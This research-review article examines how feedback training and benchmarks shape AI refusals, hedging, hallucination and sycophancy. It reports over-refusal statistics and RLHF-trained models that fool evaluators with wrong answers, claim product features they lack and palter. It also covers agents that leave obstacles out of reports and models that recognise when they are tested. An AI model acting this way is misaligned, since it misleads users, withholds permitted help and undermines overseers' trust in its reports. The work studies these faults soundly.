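Medical disclaimers became rarer too. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over the whole period, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms, 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, which suggests that they did not track the danger to the user.

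### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, measures it with 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot do well on the whole test by answering everything. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, used language models to turn harmful prompts into about 80,000 harmless ones that still look suspicious. It also includes a hard subset that strong models of the time often refused.

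In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran six models on these and other tests in August 2026. Each model saw each prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other developers agreed. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused. FalseReject is another collection of harmless prompts, and HarmBench is a collection of harmful ones.

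| Model | XSTest (safe prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

The Linux problem is nearly gone, at least in the form that XSTest measures. The test has been public for years, so developers have had time to train models on similar prompts. Models still refuse prompts in the harder collections, but those prompts were chosen because they tend to provoke refusals, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter one.

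The models that refuse the most harmless prompts on OR-Bench-Hard also tend to refuse the most harmful prompts on HarmBench, and the two rankings are almost the same. This suggests that the models differ partly in how suspicious a request must look before they refuse it. Better judgement would reduce refusals of harmless prompts without reducing refusals of harmful ones.

For Claude Opus 5, the table also leaves out prompts blocked by a separate Anthropic classifier, which a user would experience as refusals. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, in addition to the 6.2% that the model itself refused, so it accounted for almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. It also blocked 34.6% of the HarmBench prompts, bringing the total blocked or refused there to about 94%.

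Counting refusals by their opening words, as some older work did, is misleading. Over all 7,664 prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, the method gave 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%.

### Ratings or company policy?

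Raters' dislike of error probably explains few of these refusals. The main rival explanation is that developers train models on explicit safety examples and set rules about dangerous subjects, so models also refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Jordan had an AI coder classify the grounds of 20 refusals from the benchmarks, and all 20 were moral objections rather than admissions of ignorance. The sample is small and had only one automated coder, but a rewriting experiment also supports this explanation. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases. If the refusals came only from avoiding factual mistakes, the rewriting would probably have had much less effect.

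Models also refuse on the grounds that they don't know enough. Jordan asked Claude Opus 5 questions such as which institution of a certain kind is the least accountable. Two AI coders agreed that 53 of 60 refusals cited a lack of knowledge, in words like "I would be guessing". Tests built from prompts that look alarming mostly miss this kind of refusal.

Differences between developers are also hard to explain by raters' tastes. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts from biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all prompts, including the riskier ones. The benign set had only 12 prompts, each run five times, but the gap is very large. It more likely reflects different company policies on biological weapons than differences in how raters feel about mistakes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI,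 describes a similar case in which the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Medical errors are serious, but most medical questions raise no security concern. If a general aversion to error drove refusals, models should often refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and found explicit refusals in 0.44% of answers from GPT-4o, 0.06% from GPT-5.4 and none from Gemini 3 Flash. The count excludes replies that decline but still give some substantive information, so it could miss evasive hedges.

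Lambert also thinks that the over-refusals of 2023 reflected an overly cautious period of development more than RLHF itself. Safety was one of the things developers could already steer with the method. But policy and ratings overlap as causes. A company's rule can reach the model through the instructions it gives raters, and raters can add caution of their own, as Anthropic's crowd workers did when they rewarded evasive replies. OpenAI has since moved to safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within its safety policy.

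Refusals on dangerous-sounding subjects therefore seem to result mainly from policy. Vague or heavily qualified answers to harmless factual questions are more likely to result from the ratings.

### Later models that avoided less and erred more

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that later models avoid fewer questions than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training on feedback generally taught models to be cautious. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as editing a schedule, with 15 phrasings for each kind of task. They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

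Models tuned to follow instructions gave more correct answers than untuned ones, but also more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Avoidance did not generally rise with the difficulty of the question, as it would if models declined questions they could not answer. The researchers partly blame developers who set out to build models that are "never evasive".

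This is good evidence against a general drift towards caution, but weaker evidence about RLHF. Much of the avoidance in untuned models was text that failed to answer the question, as when GPT-3 replied with multiple-choice options, rather than caution. Some tuned models admitted a lack of knowledge more often, but not often enough to offset the overall drop in avoidance. Avoidance also fell in the BLOOM family, whose tuned versions had learned from example tasks without any human preference data, so instruction tuning can reduce avoidance by itself.

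The newest model in the experiment dates from 2023. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of anecdotal examples in which o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B also failed to decline tasks beyond their ability.

More recent tests give a mixed picture. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

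$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{abstained}}$$

This is close to a measure that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues used, which takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how many it gets wrong instead of declining. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones in the first results. Gemini 3 Pro led because its accuracy was higher, while hallucination rates remained high. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest accuracy, at 79%. At least some of the strongest models now usually decline questions they can't answer correctly.

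A low hallucination rate is not enough, though, because a model can achieve one by declining almost everything it would otherwise get wrong, even if it can answer few questions correctly. In earlier standings from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama declined about 31% of the questions and made up answers to 30%, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% and made up answers to almost 59%. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined nearly half of the questions, which the researchers consider too many. How often a model declines can also depend heavily on the task. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the anecdotes about missing avoidance, wrongly declined 56.77% of answerable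 questions in another test, HalluLens.

Extra reasoning has no consistent effect either. *HalluHard* (2026) found that GPT-5.2-thinking, which reasons before it answers, abstained considerably more than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure facts. The researchers suspect that reasoning made it better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. DeepSeek's models, however, abstained less when they reasoned.

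### How readers and reward models respond to stated uncertainty

Feedback can discourage hedging as well as encourage it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of uncertainty in several public preference datasets. These appeared in 5.02% of the texts that lost a comparison and 4.47% of those that won. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the losing texts, so raters seem to have disliked doubt without favouring confidence.

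A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger preference for plain statements than the mild one in the data. Among short replies about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, while replies with openings such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size means winning more than 99% of comparisons, though short replies about capitals are an artificial case.

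Newer reward models share the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to right and wrong answers. A sensible reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it was 22.6% lower on average.

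Such a bias discourages language that readers can use. In a trivia game run by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the wording was doubtful. In another version, some early answers were too confident or too hesitant, and the later ones were well calibrated. The overconfident start did more lasting damage. Participants later made the right decision 86% of the time after it, compared with 98% after the hesitant start. Each version had only 25 participants.

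People also like an outright refusal less than a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer,"* Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a series of correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Satisfaction was highest for correct answers and lowest for refusals, even though participants rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when refusals were rare, but made no clear difference when they were frequent. The participants had not asked the questions themselves and had no stake in the answers, so someone making a medical decision might react differently. Still, a company that trained on ratings like these would reward falsehoods over honest abstention. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which studied refusals on safety grounds, users reacted worst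 to a direct refusal and least badly to a partial answer.

Which effect is stronger should depend mostly on how well the rater can check the answer. Hurried raters miss many errors, so $d$ is small and a plain guess will usually beat an honest "I'm not sure". Hedging becomes more attractive when a judge checks every claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, compares descriptions claim by claim and adds a penalty to stop models from gaming the judge through systematic hedging. It allows a few words like "possibly" and "might", then cuts the reward by about 10% for each additional one. Refusal should score best where the rules penalize a bad answer heavily, as they do for questions about weapons.

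Vagueness may survive in all but the strictest of these conditions. Reward models penalise openly stated doubt, yet they favour vague answers more than people do. These findings are compatible because an answer can be vague without admitting doubt. For example, "Everyone's situation is different" sounds confident, and a fact-checker would have to mark it as true.

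## Appearing competent: confident guesses, persuasive errors and length

A vague answer is safer when a rater checks facts, but a specific answer often does better when the rater can't, because detail and a firm tone look like knowledge. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three chat models what "PGGB" stands for. None admitted that it didn't know. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

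### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. The paper also proves that abstaining never has the highest expected score under this rule, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right, however uncertain the model is.

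A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points, "I don't know" scores 0, and the model is right with probability $p$. Answering then earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold $t$, the examiner therefore sets:

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 80% it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. Without the penalty, the model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points, and even a wild guess would average more than declining. Examiners can get the same effect without subtracting points by awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know".

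The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from its readiness to guess.

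### Accuracy scoring without human raters

Kalai and colleagues first made this argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which compares models to students who bluff in written exams. The argument doesn't depend on human feedback, because the same incentive exists wherever a right answer earns credit and "I don't know" earns none, including when a program checks the answers. The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's marking guide, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, lower than a fair answer with factual errors, which could score 5 or 6.

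OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use the scores to choose training data, algorithms and the model they release. That is plausible, but the researchers did not train a model under two scoring rules and compare the results. They also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most leaderboards still reward accuracy, so the incentive can't be decisive.

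Some guessing starts earlier, in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but if a birthday appears only in one obituary, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text. Kalai and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's error rate on facts like birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

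The proof turns the language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off, and invalid otherwise. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier can do little better than chance on birthdays that the training text never mentions, so nearly every such birthday the model produces will be wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but it would then be bad at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. Later training has to teach the model when to stop guessing, and scoring it on accuracy makes that harder.

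### Stating the cost of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, a format they call an open rubric. The right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error would do, and a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model could adjust its caution to the stated penalty, as a student can adjust to an exam's marking scheme.

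To see what such tests would encourage, the researchers applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise declines to answer. The table shows the average SimpleQA score without and with this check.

| Model | Rule unstated, errors cost 0 | Rule unstated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
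|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who tracks that score has a reason to leave the check out. The check helps in the other three columns, but the gains in the third should be discounted somewhat. Errors carry no penalty there, which makes declining to answer pointless, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers.

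The second column suggests that even a hidden penalty would favour the check. Disclosing the penalty has a further effect, because a model can respond to a penalty it knows about. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated that an error loses a point. But the models didn't adjust enough. When an error lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

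Kalai and colleagues concede that the proposal has a practical weakness. Users rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question, so a model may learn to follow stated penalties but keep guessing when a question doesn't mention a penalty.

Models that guess often have some internal sign that they should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produced its first word, they measured how much it preferred the most likely opening that answers the question over the most likely opening that declines. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% to 41%.

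The researchers traced the decision to answer or decline to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers steer the model toward answering, and later ones counteract this, often too weakly. A small add-on classifier that read the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. It also cut the number of answerable questions wrongly declined by a factor of 2.5, so the models had been making errors in both directions. All ten models had already been instruction-tuned, and the experiment doesn't show which stage of training caused the errors.

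### Wrong answers that convince people

Human raters could also penalise wrong guesses, but only the ones they catch. Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF made errors harder to spot, ran the first direct test of whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more persuasive without making it more correct.

In the reading task, Llama 2 7B answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write test cases and run the code. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

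The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the better answer. For programming, a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on two or three simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

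| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares errors on the same questions. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since readers used their full three minutes either way and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The change was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending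 on the setup, making more mistakes after RLHF.

Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes invented evidence that was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards it produced plausible statistics and well-chosen quotations, and it stopped switching sides partway through an argument. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, and its errors were easier to spot.

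Error rates like these weaken any penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to every answer that looks right and deducts 3 for every error noticed. If the rater caught every error, a model that is only 60% sure would average −0.6 points by guessing, which should deter it. If the rater approves 41% of wrong answers, the same guess earns about 0.06 points on average, roughly breaking even, and at 65.1% it earns about 0.44.

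Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. The reading model scored only if its answer was right, and the programming model only if its program passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people approved grew much less than before. The new reward ignored explanations, so the reading model's explanations became unconvincing and evaluators often marked them "unsure". The comparison used 160 of the original 250 questions, but it suggests that the flawed reward caused the persuasion, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

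Both models were small even for 2024, and each had a narrow task. A stronger model might gain more from learning to be right, but its mistakes are also likely to be subtler and therefore harder for evaluators to catch.

### The Marketplace experiment

The evaluators in the reading task could at least consult the passage. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a customer asks an AI shopping assistant about products and can see only their prices. The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech made without regard for the truth.

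The researchers started from 1,200 scenarios in a simulated marketplace, each with three products and a customer who wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support in a phone. They made three versions of each scenario, 3,600 in total, by varying the assistant's information about the cheapest product. The information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not establish either. A language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer.

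They compared a model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there | Said it was unknown | Said it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature missing | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

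When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share of replies claiming that the product had it rose from about a fifth to more than four fifths, and the assistant almost never admitted that it didn't know. When it knew that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed otherwise in two thirds of cases. The odds of an unfounded positive claim rose about 21-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second. Satisfaction also improved, with more than 80% of replies receiving the top rating.

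The model might have lost track of the facts during training, which would make these replies honest mistakes. To test this, the researchers put the same facts to it as multiple-choice questions and took the probability of its first token as a measure of internal belief. They found that training had changed the claims much more than the beliefs. To summarise the gap they defined a Bullshit Index:

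$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

Here $p$ is the model's belief that a statement is true, $y$ is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if not, and $r$ is the correlation between them. An index near 0 means the model's claims either closely follow its beliefs (positive $r$) or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's would (negative $r$). An index near 1 means its claims are almost unrelated to its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

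That rise does not necessarily mean the model has become indifferent to the truth. A model whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and which claims a feature whenever its belief exceeds 0.5, has an index of about 0.13. If it lowers that threshold to 0.1, the index rises to about 0.48, although its beliefs still determine every claim. A bias towards good news can therefore look like disregard for truth, though the distinction matters little to the customer who buys the wrong phone. The trained assistant seems to have kept some sensitivity to the facts, since the table shows that it claimed the feature in 97.8% of cases where the feature was present and 67.9% of cases where it was missing.

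Liang and colleagues also found that the assistant's most harmful way of misleading people after RLHF was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker who examined only the individual statements would miss this. The harm associated with paltering, measured by how well customers' purchases served them, rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale after RLHF, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same.

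The experiment rewarded only customer satisfaction, and customers couldn't check the answers. Commercial developers mix several rewards, including some for correctness, and use far larger models than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones tested here. In a separate set of 2,400 advice scenarios, paltering rose by only 7.9% and unverified claims by 9.4%, compared with 57.8% and 55.6% in the marketplace. People barely agreed with each other about which replies contained such rhetoric, although the automated judge matched the majority view in 70 to 90% of cases.

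### Length and layout as signs of effort

Length, like a firm tone, can impress a rater. An answer with five headed sections looks as if it took effort, even to a rater who doesn't read it closely. Wen and colleagues cite an early experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023), who trained a model against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The model learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

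Length is at best a clue to knowledge, and people don't seem to want extra words for their own sake. In the five-trait test of reward models, people chose the longer version of an answer only about a third of the time.

A leaderboard based on people's votes has the same problem, since a model can climb it by writing more. Chatbot Arena introduced a correction in 2024, known as style control. The method adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

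$$P(\text{model 1 wins})=\sigma\big(\theta_1-\theta_2+\gamma\,(s_1-s_2)\big)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the strengths of the two models, $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure a feature of their answers such as length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes in general. Suppose a wordy model wins 60% of its comparisons with a terse one, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. A real version includes several features, such as headings, lists and bold text.

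Style control adjusts the ranking statistically but leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will still reward length. If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, the adjustment also removes some of the credit they deserve. It can't correct for features that nobody measures, such as an expert tone.

Automated judges may not help much either. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics, where correctness is clear-cut.

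Padding does less damage than misleading claims. In the marketplace, Liang and colleagues found that RLHF increased empty rhetoric by 39.8%, but this rhetoric had no clear effect on how well people's purchases served them. The main harm was probably the time people spent reading it.

Developers now also have a commercial reason to keep output short, because every word costs money to generate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Those tokens probably include the model's working as well as its final answer, so the claim is weak evidence that answers have become shorter, though it shows that length is no longer simply a selling point.

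### Agents that leave out what went wrong

An AI agent carries out a task with tools such as a browser or a code editor and then reports on its work. Often the user reads only the report. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise sales from three regional files, and one is missing. A report based on the other two can look complete, with totals and a tidy chart, and the manager is unlikely to notice the gap unless the report mentions it. Reporting an obstacle like this is the agent's equivalent of saying "I don't know", and it makes the work look less finished.

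In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models can recognise and report obstacles when told to, and that the problem is largely their default behaviour.

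OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), both have a section on this behaviour called "Blocker Deception". The update also lists a test with a broken search tool. An omission can happen without the motive that the word "deception" suggests. For example, a model trained to write brief reports has less room for caveats.

Test results may also understate how often agents do this in ordinary use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card. Mowshowitz expects test scores to become more misleading as this continues, and therefore treats an unchanged score as a decline.

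These results do not show that human feedback causes the omissions, because they compare finished models that differ in many aspects of their training. Raters who reward reports that look complete could produce the behaviour, as the theory of feedback from people with a partial view predicts, but so could automatic scoring. Kalai and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, gives zero to both a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty, so an agent trained on tasks scored this way would gain nothing by admitting uncertainty.

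Wen and colleagues' programming experiment makes this second explanation more credible. The reward came only from two simple tests, not from human ratings, yet the model still learned to write faulty programs that people approved. To measure how much human feedback affects agents' reports, developers would have to give the same agent the same obstacles before and after preference training, then repeat the comparison with a reward that checks whether the report mentions those obstacles.

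## Being agreeable: assent, flattery and yielding to challenge

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved wrong answers because they couldn't find the mistakes. A wrong answer that agrees with the user can win approval even when the mistake is easy to find, because most people enjoy hearing that they are right.

Sycophancy takes at least five forms. A chat model can accept a false claim, adopt the user's opinion, praise weak work, approve of something the user did, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. Accepting a false claim and dropping a correct answer are the easiest to measure because evaluators can check them against facts, while the other three need some other standard.

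### How researchers test each behaviour

Tests for agreement with false claims use misleading hints from the user, like those in Shapira and colleagues' prompts. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that even a user's hesitant wrong guess could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%.

Questions of opinion have no correct answers to score a model against, but researchers can measure how often its answers match the user's views. For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had a language model write short biographies of imaginary users with different views on politics, philosophy and language research. They put each biography before a multiple-choice question and counted how often the model being tested picked the answer that user would favour. A model that ignored the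 biographies would have given every user the same answers, but the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, picked the user's favoured answer more than 90% of the time on the questions about philosophy and language research.

To study praise, Sharma and colleagues had the model review a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution after the user said they liked it, disliked it or had written it. The text was identical each time, so a kinder review had to result from the user's remark.

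*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines approval of the user's conduct. It uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others, and counts the ways a reply can protect that image, such as comforting the user or accepting a doubtful premise in the question. In one test, which works even when nobody can say who was right, the model was given each dispute twice, told once by each party. It sided with both in 48% of cases.

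*SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give way when challenged. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered mathematical and medical questions, and the researchers then sent rebuttals, some of which simply contradicted the answer while others included a citation. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, but about three quarters of those changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The models went from right to wrong in 14.7% of cases, and only these changes count as sycophancy in the sense used here. Rebuttals with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong.

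### Why a score on one test need not predict another

A reply can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you." The reply contradicts the user, so it would count as independent on a test of agreement, but it also tells the user what they probably hoped to hear.

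The tests also depend on different abilities. A model can resist a false hint only if it knows the fact, and a model that doesn't know it may sensibly treat the user's guess as evidence. Better knowledge should therefore improve the score on false claims, but there is no particular reason to expect it to make a model franker about a bad poem.

These behaviours also appear to be separate inside the models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement correspond to different patterns of internal activity, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken one with little effect on the others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One of them, giving up a stated answer when a user objects, is largely absent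 before post-training.

So a developer who reports that a new model is "less sycophantic" has said rather little unless the report also names the test.

### The case for human feedback

The idea that human feedback encourages sycophancy comes mainly from Sharma and colleagues. They first tested five assistants trained with human feedback (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B) and found all five sycophantic across four kinds of test. Besides the false hints and the reviews, the tests included poems that the user credited to the wrong poet and a plain challenge such as "Are you sure?". After that challenge, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

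Similar training might not have caused the fault that the five models shared, so the researchers examined the ratings. They took about 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features. They then fitted a statistical model that used those labels to predict the rater's choice, with about 71% accuracy on new pairs. With the other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors that a rater would prefer an answer.

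They also compared three responses to each of 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement of the mistake. The preference model used in training Claude 2 (a reward model, in the terms used here) scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction did far better, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored below the endorsement about 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

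The difference between the two corrections matters because part of the raters' apparent preference for agreement is probably a preference for fuller answers, which a correction can satisfy by including an explanation. The preference that remains on the hard misconceptions seems to come more from the raters' own ignorance, which a more courteous answer would not fix.

The role of training in sycophancy is less clear. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the Claude 2 preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others did not, and the model being trained was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. They concluded that human preferences are part of the cause, but their data don't show how much of the finished model's sycophancy those preferences explain.

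### How often models side with the user

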